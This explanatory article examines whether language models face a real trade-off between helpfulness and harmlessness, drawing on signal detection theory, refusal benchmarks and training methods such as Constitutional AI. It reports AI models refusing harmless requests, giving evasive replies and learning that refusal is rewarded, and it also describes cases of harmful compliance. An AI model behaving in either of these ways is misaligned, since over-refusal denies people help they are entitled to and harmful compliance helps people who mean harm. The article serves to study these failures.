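# Helpfulness and harmlessness in AI models: do joint gains show there is no trade-off?

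## Two kinds of error, and what it means to reduce both

Helpfulness and harmlessness are two aims in training AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A helpful model does the task or answers the question a person gives it. A harmless model avoids offensive output and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed these aims, along with honesty, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The same paper said that the best behaviour would involve a compromise between the aims, because some people will ask for help with things that hurt others.

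Some later training methods and safety filters nevertheless make a model both refuse fewer harmless requests and assist with fewer harmful ones. This may mean that reducing one kind of error never required increasing the other. It may also mean only that earlier models balanced the two poorly, and that better models still involve a trade-off.

A model that can either answer or refuse a request can make two kinds of error. One is refusing a request it should have answered, which is called an over-refusal or false refusal. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill (stop) a running Python process, and the model might decline because the question contains the word "kill". The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The other error is answering a request it should have refused, such as by explaining step by step how to get into an ex-partner's email account.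 This is called harmful compliance or a miss, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

Developers count both errors as failures, though not always as equal ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, states that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the company considers the risk of too much caution as real as the risk of harm. It adds that the vast majority of everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, involve no fundamental conflict. The dispute is therefore about the minority of requests near the border between harmless and harmful.

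### How the tension was first measured

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models that offered two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The team used these choices to train preference models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer, and then used the preference models' scores as the reward in training the chatbot.

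To see how much the two sets of choices conflicted, the team trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percent. A model trained on only one kind of data scored far below the 50 percent expected by chance on the other, so it picked the wrong reply more often than not. A rule that favours full, obliging answers will tend to pick the worse reply when the request is harmful.

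Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data mostly fixed this, and the proportions mattered less for larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from one to ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggested that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

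The team also blamed part of the problem on its own data. Some early chatbots told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had always picked the *more harmful* reply in red-teaming, so the data showed what to avoid but never what a good response to a harmful request looks like. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The first measurement of the tension therefore gave some support to both sides of the later argument. The team expected some opposition on principle, since harmlessness often constrains helpfulness, but part of it shrank with bigger models and better-chosen data.

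### What the test sets contain

Measuring both errors requires two kinds of request. For the harmful kind, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 behaviours in *HarmBench*, 400 in text alone and 110 with images. They chose behaviours that break laws or widely held norms, in seven categories including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. It has 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible, such as how to kill a person, all written by hand. The counterparts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that newer models answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions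 properly, and used language models to build a much larger set. One model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused, and 600 toxic prompts as a check against models that answer everything.

### Joint gain, trade-off curve and frontier

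Four invented systems are enough to define the remaining terms.

| System | False refusals per 100 harmless requests | Misses per 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 15 |
| D | 18 | 3 |

The step from A to B is a *joint gain* because it lowers both errors. Suppose C and D are the same model as B, with the same training, except that the developer has made C slower to refuse and D quicker. The three points lie on one *trade-off curve*, the set of error pairs that a system can reach when only its readiness to refuse changes. The ends of the curve are the same for every system. At one end, the model refuses everything, so it has no misses but is, as Röttger and colleagues observe, completely useless. At the other, it answers everything, so it has no false refusals but misses every harmful request.

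B makes fewer errors of both kinds than A. Moving from B to C would mean refusing six fewer harmless requests in every hundred but letting through eight more harmful ones. With D, four more harmful requests would be stopped, but eight more harmless ones would be refused. Whoever runs B still has to decide between these options, and the improvement from A to B doesn't show which is better.

The *frontier* is the set of best error pairs that any system can attain under stated limits of method, information and cost. A system on the frontier can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, while a system inside it can reduce both. A is inside the frontier, because B has less of both errors. We can't tell from the table whether B is on the frontier or also well inside it.

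Measurements show that a change can trade one error for the other and that both errors can be lower at once. Röttger and colleagues tested an early model from the French company Mistral with and without a standing instruction to behave safely. The instruction cut the share of unsafe questions the model fully complied with from 64% to 3.5%, but raised the share of safe questions it fully refused from 0.8% to 9.6%. On the same questions, GPT-4 did better than the instructed Mistral model on both measures, fully complying with 0.5% of the unsafe questions and fully refusing 6.4% of the safe ones. A new version of a model can also reduce one error while increasing the other. Anthropic reported that on coding tests related to cybersecurity, its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. As Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System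 Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a model may refuse more harmful requests because it is better at telling them apart from safe ones or just because it refuses more readily, so refusal counts alone do not explain such a change.

The frontier also appears among real models. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, compared 21 openly available models. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe output on 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe output on 0.16% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe output on 29.7% of toxic ones. Falcon-3-7B gave no unsafe output but refused 9.5% of harmless prompts. Compared with Qwen, each of these last two models does better on one error and worse on the other.

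Someone choosing among the three formally faces a trade-off, but hardly anyone would accept 29 more misses per hundred harmful requests to avoid half a false refusal per hundred harmless ones. A frontier can bend so sharply that most people would pick the same point on it. This frontier also covers only the models that Hasan and Biswas tested, and a better model would change it.

### Two readings of a joint gain

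On the first reading, the two aims conflicted because training methods were crude. Training a model to react to alarming words produced A, B shows that better training removes the problem, and there is no particular reason for progress to stop at B. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) states outright that the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness is not a zero-sum game.

On the second reading, A was a poor system. It was inside the frontier, where joint gains are always available, so its replacement by B is no evidence that the frontier doesn't exist. A single joint gain does refute the claim that the aims are strictly zero-sum. But it is compatible with the second reading, on which the choice between the aims begins once the avoidable errors are gone.

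Many errors have probably been avoidable. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used about 10,000 prompts, including groups of paraphrases with the same harmless intent, and found models that accept one wording and refuse a close variant. If the wording carries no information about harm, these refusals protect nobody. A model that stopped reacting to such differences could plausibly reduce both kinds of error, since the same sensitivity to wording presumably lets some harmful requests through. This finding fits both readings. On the first, it is an example of what the whole tension consists of, while on the second, it is a sign of how far inside the frontier the models were.

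Since both readings predict the step from A to B, that step can't decide between them. They part over what happens next.

If there is no frontier, or more precisely if the frontier is the corner where both errors are zero, B's successors should keep reducing both errors with no apparent lower limit. B has a trade-off curve today, as any imperfect system does, but the curve should shrink toward the corner until C and D are so close that the choice between them hardly matters. If A was instead inside a frontier some way from the corner, joint gains should become smaller and harder to find while the limits stay the same, and then stop with errors left over. Those errors should be on requests where more training does not help, because the information that separates the harmless case from the harmful one is missing from the model's input. Developers who weigh the two errors differently should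 also keep choosing different settings, however good their systems become.

A long run of joint gains would fit the first reading only somewhat better than the second. If the early systems were very bad, they could have improved on both kinds of error for a long time before reaching any frontier. Stronger evidence would come from testing whether changing the best current systems' readiness to refuse still trades one error for the other, and from looking at what sort of requests they still get wrong.

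### Which frontier?

Whether the claim "there is no frontier" is true depends on which limits the speaker holds fixed, and much of the disagreement arises because people don't state those limits.

The narrowest kind of frontier is the limit of one training method. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training for safety and helpfulness at once only produced another point on the same downward line, even though the training data included models that scored highly on both. Better pairs of scores were therefore possible, and the line showed only what that method could achieve. When a new method beats a line like this, the result is a joint gain and the first reading is right about that line, but this doesn't settle how much further both scores could improve.

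How far a model can reduce both kinds of error depends on the information available to it. Cui and colleagues cite a question from someone who claims to run a small shop and wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. Suppose that 100 people send exactly these words, 95 of them shopkeepers and 5 of them thieves. Answering them all gives five misses, while refusing them all gives 95 false refusals. Refusing a fifth of them at random gives, on average, 19 false refusals and four misses. Training on the text of the request can't reduce one error without increasing the other, because the shopkeepers and the thieves send the same text.

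More information, such as a verified business account or the earlier conversation, could help by moving the frontier. A different sort of answer could also help, such as one that explains how to spot shoplifters but not how to avoid being caught, because the model is then not limited to answering in full or refusing. A test set will not normally reveal the problem, since it gives each text a single label. OR-Bench, for example, labels the shopkeeper's question as one that a model should answer. A model could in principle reach zero on both errors on such a set while still answering real thieves.

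The limiting case is an ideal judge, who knows who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Given a settled definition of harm, this judge makes neither error, so the frontier shrinks to a single point where both error rates are zero. Someone still has to settle that definition, and Askell and colleagues noted in 2021 that people and cultures differ on what is harmful and how harmful it is.

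## How signal detection separates better judgement from a different threshold

A refusal count mixes how well a system tells harmful requests from harmless ones with how readily it refuses. Signal detection theory, much of which engineers developed in the mid-twentieth century to read noisy radar signals, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from radiology. In the 1940s, radiologists were puzzled and worried that different readers sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some readers needed less evidence than others before they reported disease, so two readers could be equally good at telling diseased from healthy X-rays and still disagree.

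### A score and a cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that the system gives each request a single score for how harmful it seems, and that the decision depends on this score. The score doesn't have to be observable. Among harmless requests, a question about the capital of Peru will score very low, while one about killing a Python process may score higher. Scores for harmful requests vary too, since some are blatant and others are disguised.

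The simplest version of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, or standard deviation. The units are arbitrary, so let the average harmless score be 0 and the standard deviation be 1. The system's discriminability, d' (read "d-prime"), is how far the average harmful score lies above 0. If d' is 0, the two curves coincide and the system does no better than chance. As d' grows, the curves overlap less.

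The system refuses every request that scores above a cut-off, k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, which any spreadsheet can calculate. A share Φ(k) of harmless requests falls below the cut-off and gets an answer, so

false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(k).

The harmful curve has the same shape but sits d' units to the right, which puts the cut-off k − d' units from its average. So

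correct refusal rate = 1 − Φ(k − d'), and miss rate = Φ(k − d').

In practice a tester knows the error rates and wants to recover d' and the cut-off. Call the correct refusal rate H (for hits) and the false refusal rate FA (for false alarms), and let z be the reverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The normal curve is symmetrical, so 1 − Φ(k) equals Φ(−k). This gives z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k:

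d' = z(H) − z(FA).

Adding them gives d' − 2k. Halving that and reversing the sign gives the usual measure of the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)] = k − d'/2.

The criterion c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0, both error rates are equal. A system with a negative c refuses more readily than it would at c = 0, and one with a positive c needs more evidence before it refuses. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Their worked figure has a d' of 2 and a cut-off of 0.5, which in this setting would produce false alarms on 30.85% of the harmless cases and hits on 93.32% of the harmful ones. Applying the formulas to those two rates gives d' = 2 and c = −0.5.

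### A joint gain in numbers

The table below compares an old system with a d' of 2 to a new one with a d' of 3, which is shown at three cut-offs.

| System | d' | k | c | False refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| New | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| New | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| New | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The new system at k = 1.5 has less than half the old system's rate of both errors. The developer could instead have used the whole improvement to reduce misses, leaving false refusals unchanged (k = 1), or to reduce false refusals, leaving misses unchanged (k = 2). Every cut-off between 1 and 2 gives a joint gain over the old system. At k = 1.2 the new system wrongly refuses 11.5% of harmless requests and misses 3.6% of harmful ones, and at k = 1.8 these figures swap.

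Outside that range, the improvement looks like an ordinary trade-off. At k = 2.5, the new system refuses only 0.6% of harmless requests but misses 30.9% of harmful ones. The developer has both improved the system's judgement and loosened its threshold, as the d' calculation shows. Without that calculation, someone who saw misses almost double might well conclude that the developer had only loosened the threshold.

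A joint gain always raises the calculated d', because fewer false refusals make z(FA) smaller and fewer misses make z(H) larger, but d' can also rise without a joint gain. Moving a single cut-off can never produce a joint gain, whatever the shape of the curves, because a higher cut-off turns some refusals into answers but never turns an answer into a refusal. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the two distributions overlap less, which happens if their averages move apart or their spreads shrink.

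The invented systems A to D fit this pattern. A has a d' of about 2.0. B, C and D each have a d' of about 2.8, with criteria of −0.1, 0.4 and −0.5 respectively, as expected if they are one model with three settings.

Plain accuracy would not reveal this. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people taking a memory test that mixes faces they have studied with new ones. One correctly recognises 84% of the studied faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the studied faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d' of 2 and differ only in how readily they say yes, but their average accuracy is 84% and 74%, which makes the first person's memory look better. A safety benchmark that averaged its two scores could likewise rank two equally discerning models far apart. Researchers have begun to apply this decomposition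 to AI systems, and have found both shifts in threshold and improvements in judgement. On tests of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports a change between DeepSeek versions that was almost purely a shift in criterion, whereas d' also rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

### Why the curve slopes everywhere

Moving k from very high to very low produces every pair of rates that one system can reach. Plotted with false refusals on the horizontal axis and correct refusals on the vertical axis, these pairs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Plotting misses instead of correct refusals flips the curve vertically to give the trade-off curve.

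To see why it slopes, lower the cut-off by a tiny amount. The requests whose scores lie in the thin slice just crossed now get refusals instead of answers. The share of harmful requests in that slice is proportional to the height of the harmful curve at k, and the share of harmless ones to the height of the harmless curve. The slope of the ROC curve is therefore the ratio of the two heights, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For normal curves of equal spread it works out as

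slope = exp(d'k − d'²/2).

Moving the cut-off to reduce one error always increases the other, but the size of the increase varies a great deal. For the new system, with a d' of 3, raising the cut-off slightly from k = 1 lets through about 0.2 extra harmful requests per hundred for each harmless request per hundred that it stops refusing. That figure rises to 1 at k = 1.5 and about 4.5 at k = 2.

The exception is when the distributions do not overlap. If every harmful request scored higher than every harmless one, the developer could put the cut-off in the gap and make neither error. Normal curves always overlap, so this cannot happen in this version of the theory, but both error rates can get very close to zero. With a balanced cut-off, each error rate is Φ(−d'/2), which is 15.9% when d' is 2, 2.3% when it is 4, 0.13% when it is 6 and about 0.003% when it is 8. These last figures depend heavily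 on the assumed shape of the curves far from their centres. A small group of well-disguised harmful requests that scored like harmless ones would keep the real miss rate much higher.

A sloping curve is weaker evidence for a lasting trade-off than it may seem, because the curve still slopes at a d' of 8, where few people would care where a system sat on it. The two readings of a joint gain disagree about whether d' has a ceiling low enough for the remaining errors to matter, and the mathematics is compatible with both. It also doesn't determine the best cut-off, which depends on the base rate and on how serious each error is relative to the other, as the lecture notes *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) point out.

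### One pair of error rates is not a curve

A typical test of a released model gives one false refusal rate and one miss rate, which together mark a single point on a curve. The formulas can derive d' and the rest of the curve from that point only by assuming equal spreads. Without that assumption, many curves could pass through the same point.

Suppose two systems both give harmless requests scores that follow the standard normal curve. In the first, scores for harmful requests average 2 and have the same spread as those for harmless ones. In the second, scores for harmful requests average 3 but have twice the spread, because harmful requests range more widely from blatant to subtle.

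| Cut-off | False refusals, either system | Misses, equal spread | Misses, double spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 30.9% |

The two systems would perform identically in a test at a cut-off of 1. But a developer who wanted very few false refusals would do much better with the second, and one who wanted very few misses would do better with the first. The area under the ROC curve, the most common one-number summary of the curve, can also hide such differences. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two curves with the same area. If false alarms must stay below 10%, a classifier on one curve can catch up to 80% of the true cases, while one on the other can catch only 50%.

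Finding a real curve requires moving the threshold and measuring the errors at each setting. Gupta and Tanwisuth say they instead calculated the curves in their study of system prompts from the equal-spread formula and each model's average d'. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured a real curve by giving a model an explicit score. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to begin each refusal with one special marker and each answer with another. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal marker, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold, which the user can change without retraining the model.

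The team varied this threshold on 1,000 requests that the model should have declined and 379 similar ones that it should have answered. Correct and false refusals rose together, tracing out a curve. When the training data included about 1,000 extra examples of acceptable requests close to the border, training with the markers gave a better balance of false and missed refusals than training without them, though the improved model still needed a threshold. Besides harmful requests, the test included questions that a model should decline because they are incomplete or because it can't know the answer, so the curves don't isolate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

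### Three routes to the same joint gain

For any fixed information about the requests, there is a best possible curve, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reserves the strict sense of "ROC curve" for it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes how to reach it. The system calculates how many times more common each request's features are among harmful requests than among harmless ones, and refuses the requests with the highest ratios. No other rule using the same information can have fewer misses at the same rate of false refusals. This curve is the frontier for that information, and any system below it could reduce both errors without learning anything new about the request.

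The joint gain from 15.9% to 6.7% could come from removing random inconsistency, using better evidence, or widening the set of possible answers.

Inconsistency arises because language models normally choose their words partly at random, to a degree that depends on a setting called temperature. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose a system's information supports a d' of 3, with the cut-off at 1.5, but chance adds noise to every score with a standard deviation of 1.12. Combined with the original standard deviation of 1, this gives a total of √(1 + 1.12²), or about 1.5. The averages are still 3 units apart, but that is now only two standard deviations, so the system performs as if its d' were 2 and makes each error 15.9% of the time. Removing the noise lowers both error rates to 6.7%, which brings the system up to the existing frontier without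 moving it.

Real models vary in this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). Verdicts changed more often at higher temperatures, as we would expect if chance caused the changes. One model, examined more closely, gave unstable verdicts on 89% of requests about copyrighted material but on none of the 15 about self-harm, which suggests that the copyright requests lay near its cut-off. Some of the variation came from the language model that Larsen used as a judge. Larsen tested only harmful requests, so we can't tell from the results how many false refusals a steadier model would avoid.

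Consistency helps only where chance was overriding information the system had. It can't separate the shopkeepers from the thieves who send the same question, and a consistent system can also repeat the same mistakes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests a method that, for requests it flags, returns the refusal the model would give with the randomness switched off. The method preserved more of these refusals than ordinary sampling in 207 of 210 comparisons and tied in the other three. But the standard was the model's own non-random behaviour, which includes any false refusals, so the result shows steadier decisions, not necessarily better ones.

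Better evidence raises d' itself. If a second clue about a request is independent of the first, among harmful and harmless requests alike, the best way of combining them gives

combined d' = √(d₁² + d₂²).

A system with a d' of 2 would reach 3 if it gained an independent clue with a d' of about 2.24. A clue that only repeats information the system already uses adds nothing, however good it is alone.

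A clue from outside the request, such as a verified business account, moves the frontier by improving the best attainable curve. If the clue was in the request all along and the system ignored it, using it only brings the system closer to the existing frontier. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to use evidence a model already has. The model drafts a reply, and the method then checks the request against fixed rules. If no rule applies, it calculates a refusal score from the model's activations on reading the request. When the score strongly conflicts with the draft, the method replaces a harmful answer with a refusal or has the model try again after a needless refusal. Otherwise it keeps the draft. Chang and colleagues report that refusals became more reliable while the model kept most of its usefulness. The method still needs two cut-offs, one for allowing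 and one for refusing, which they set separately for each model.

A system can even improve by making better use of the same score. Suppose a filter counts alarming words. If people with bad intentions learn to avoid those words, requests with none may be riskier than requests with a few, and refusing only requests above a cut-off is then the wrong rule. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, proved that a curve obtained by thresholding a score is the best possible for that score exactly when it never bends inwards. They also give a procedure for turning a curve that does bend inwards into the best one.

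Widening the set of possible answers can produce the same joint gain while d' stays at 2. The system could answer fully when the score is below 0.5, refuse when it is above 1.5, and give a limited answer in between, like the advice on spotting shoplifters. Flat refusals of harmless requests then fall to 6.7%, and so do full answers to harmful ones. This moves the frontier even though the system is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

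The drawback is the middle band, which contains 24.2% of the harmless requests and 24.2% of the harmful ones. If a limited answer withholds half of what a harmless user needed and gives a harmful user half of what they wanted, it can fairly be counted as half an error in either case. Each error rate is then 18.8%, which is worse than the 15.9% of the plain yes-or-no system. In this example, limited answers lower the error rates only if each one counts as less than about 38% of a full error for both groups. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether developers can write partial answers that serve legitimate users much better than malicious ones.

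All three routes lead to the same pair of error rates, so the error rates alone can't show which route a developer took. To find out, evaluators can send the same request many times to measure inconsistency, compare what two systems had access to to see whether one had new information, and read the replies to see whether they include partial answers.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula for d' assumes that harmless and harmful scores have the same spread. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change d'. For the system above whose harmful scores had double the spread, the formula gives 1.5 at a cut-off of 0, 2 at a cut-off of 1, and 2.5 at a cut-off of 2. A researcher who didn't know this would report a large improvement in judgement where there was none. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the problem cannot be detected from yes-or-no data. Detecting it requires graded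 ratings, which show how the two error rates change together over several cut-offs.

There is some reason to expect unequal spreads in language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well three models' confidence in their answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. In all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, the confidence scores were more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones, in some cases by nearly two to one. That ratio may not carry over from factual confidence to refusal. But the possibility of unequal spreads makes a small change in d' hard to interpret if c has also moved a lot. A joint gain avoids this problem because moving a single cut-off cannot produce one, whatever the spreads.

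Cacioli also found that changing the temperature shifted the threshold and raised the area under the curve, even though the models gave fewer correct answers. Before collecting data, Cacioli had predicted that only the threshold would move. Temperature changes what a model writes, and so changes the scores themselves.

Another assumption is that the evidence reduces to one dimension with one cut-off. An ideal decision-maker loses nothing by this, because all of a request's features can be combined into a single likelihood ratio, as *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* explains for the general case. But real systems may apply different standards to different topics. Suppose that half of all requests concern chemistry and half concern hacking, and that in each topic harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a d' of 2. A system that refuses chemistry questions above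 a score of 0 wrongly refuses 50% of the harmless ones and misses 2.3% of the harmful ones. If it refuses hacking questions only above 2, those two rates are swapped. Overall, both error rates are 26.1%. Setting both cut-offs to 1 lowers both rates to 15.9%.

That is a joint gain, and the overall d' rises from about 1.3 to 2, although the system has become no better at judging either chemistry or hacking questions. The developer has only made the thresholds for the two topics match. This is another plausible way to catch up with the frontier for systems that developers patched topic by topic. Jain and colleagues built a tool suited to such repairs, with separate refusal markers for five kinds of request, so that a user can adjust each without changing the others. To tell whether a joint gain reflects better judgement, a tester therefore has to measure d' within each topic as well as overall.

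The theory also assumes a yes-or-no response. When Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d', they counted every reply other than a refusal as a non-refusal, including limited help and requests for clarification. A model that asks what a harmful request is for therefore gets the same score as one that complies. With the instructions they tested, models asked for clarification in about a third of all replies, roughly twice as often as they refused. The choice of scoring rule can change the result. In the example with limited answers, the same replies give a d' of 2 if only flat refusals count as refusals, and a d' of 3 if a limited answer counts as correct for both kinds of request.

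d' is also hard to measure for very good systems, because z is infinite when an error rate is exactly zero. Researchers make small corrections for this, such as counting zero errors as half an error. A model with no misses in 100 harmful requests then has a miss rate of 0.5% and a z(H) of 2.58, and a model with no misses in 1,000 has 0.05% and 3.29. The second model's calculated d' is 0.7 higher even if the two models are identical, because its test was longer.

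## The view that the tension comes from crude methods

On this view, developers accidentally trained the conflict into their models. They rewarded models for avoiding difficult subjects and taught them to react to how a request sounds instead of what an answer would make possible. Both mistakes cause false refusals without preventing much harm, so correcting them should make a model more helpful with little or no loss of safety. Anthropic tested this in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025, each by changing what training rewarded.

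### A signal that rewarded evasion

Anthropic's chatbot of April 2022 often refused controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this behavior to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful messages.

A later experiment shows how lopsided that signal was. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models (another name for preference models) on the same 2022 data and tested them on pairs of replies to XSTest questions, one answering the question and the other refusing. Models trained only on the harmlessness half of the data correctly preferred the refusal for 98.7% of the unsafe questions, but correctly preferred the answer for only 5.8% of the safe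 ones, where guessing would have given 50%. Treated as refusal rates, these figures give a d' of only about 0.6 and a criterion of about −1.9. The harmlessness score contained little information about which requests were harmful, and a chatbot trained to maximise it would mostly learn to refuse.

Adding the helpfulness data did not fully solve the problem. Of the safe XSTest questions that at least one specialised model got right, reward models trained on both halves got only about 68% right. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the two aims relied partly on the same neurons, which had to serve incompatible purposes. Their models were much smaller than any current chatbot, and the 2022 data suggested that this interference is weaker in larger models.

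The wording of training examples can also lead a model to rely on surface features. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock refusal sentences have this effect, while *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to harmless phrases that happen to appear in harmful training requests.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model applying 16 short written principles. Crowdworkers still judged helpfulness.

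The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful replied to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When someone wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The team then told the model to criticise its reply using one of the principles and rewrite it. The new reply said that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The team trained a fresh model on these rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

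In the second stage, that model wrote two replies to each provocative prompt, and another language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training followed the April 2022 method.

The rewritten replies gave the model examples of good responses to bad requests, which the earlier data had lacked. The principles were also easy to change. When some models became preachy or accusatory, the team reworded the principles to discourage this, and behaviour seemed to improve.

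To compare the models, crowdworkers talked to two at a time and chose the better reply at each step. The team turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Bai and colleagues found that the constitutional models were less harmful than the older ones at a given level of helpfulness, and almost never evasive. In a memo on the method, Anthropic (2023) called this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another. Anthropic described the constitutional models as both more helpful and more harmless than models trained in the standard way.

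Some of the gain came from a new definition of a good reply. In the April 2022 tests, crowdworkers chose the less harmful reply, even if it was evasive. For the new tests, the team told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The older model had learned from data collected under the old instructions, so its training had encouraged evasiveness. Its harmlessness rating in the new tests fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. On a separate scale that measured only harm, it did not get worse.

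Someone who blames crude methods can accept all this, because the old instructions were part of the crude method. But the ratings mix harm with evasiveness, so the improvement doesn't show an equally large fall in harmful compliance.

There were also signs of a remaining trade-off. When the model that judged harmlessness reasoned step by step before choosing, the chatbot trained on its choices seemed slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful. The team also plotted successive stages of each model's training and said the points roughly outlined a frontier for each. The constitutional models' frontier was better than the older one, but its shape still suggested that gains in harmlessness came with some loss of helpfulness.

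### Rewarding the answer instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI's later method deals mainly with the other mistake, judging requests by how they sound. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two pyrotechnics prompts that ask for exactly the same technical details, although one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. Suspicious wording is some evidence of a person's intentions, but anyone who gets a refusal can reword the question. A model that reacts this way may therefore help malicious users who word their requests carefully while refusing legitimate users who don't.

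With safe completion, OpenAI trains the model to give as much help as its safety policy allows. The first stage of training uses example answers, which a model writes after reading the written policy for the relevant type of harm. The policy is then left out of the prompt, so that the model being trained has to learn to apply it from memory. Each example uses one of three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, for a harmless request.
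- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, for a subject that the policy restricts but doesn't forbid.
- A refusal with redirection, which briefly explains why the model can't help and suggests something constructive.

In one example of the third kind, someone asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines to advise them, says this is illegal and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

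The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. One scores safety, s, giving 1 to an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 to one that seriously breaks it, and something in between for a minor violation. The other scores helpfulness, h. An answer can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a clear explanation of the refusal. The reward is

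r = h · s.

The table below shows how this works for a dual-use request, with invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

For a harmless request, the full answer would have an s of 1 and so receive the maximum reward. This encourages the model to answer fully when that is safe, and to find the most useful safe answer when it isn't. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0 to both a perfectly helpful but dangerous answer and a perfectly safe but useless one, whereas a reward of h + s would give both 1.

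The formula still allows a trade-off between the two aims. An answer with an h of 1 and an s of 0.8 scores 0.8, which is more than a fully compliant answer with an h of 0.7. A minor violation can therefore raise the overall score if it makes the answer useful enough. How often this happens depends on how severely the developers penalize minor violations, which is a decision about how much risk to accept for a more helpful answer.

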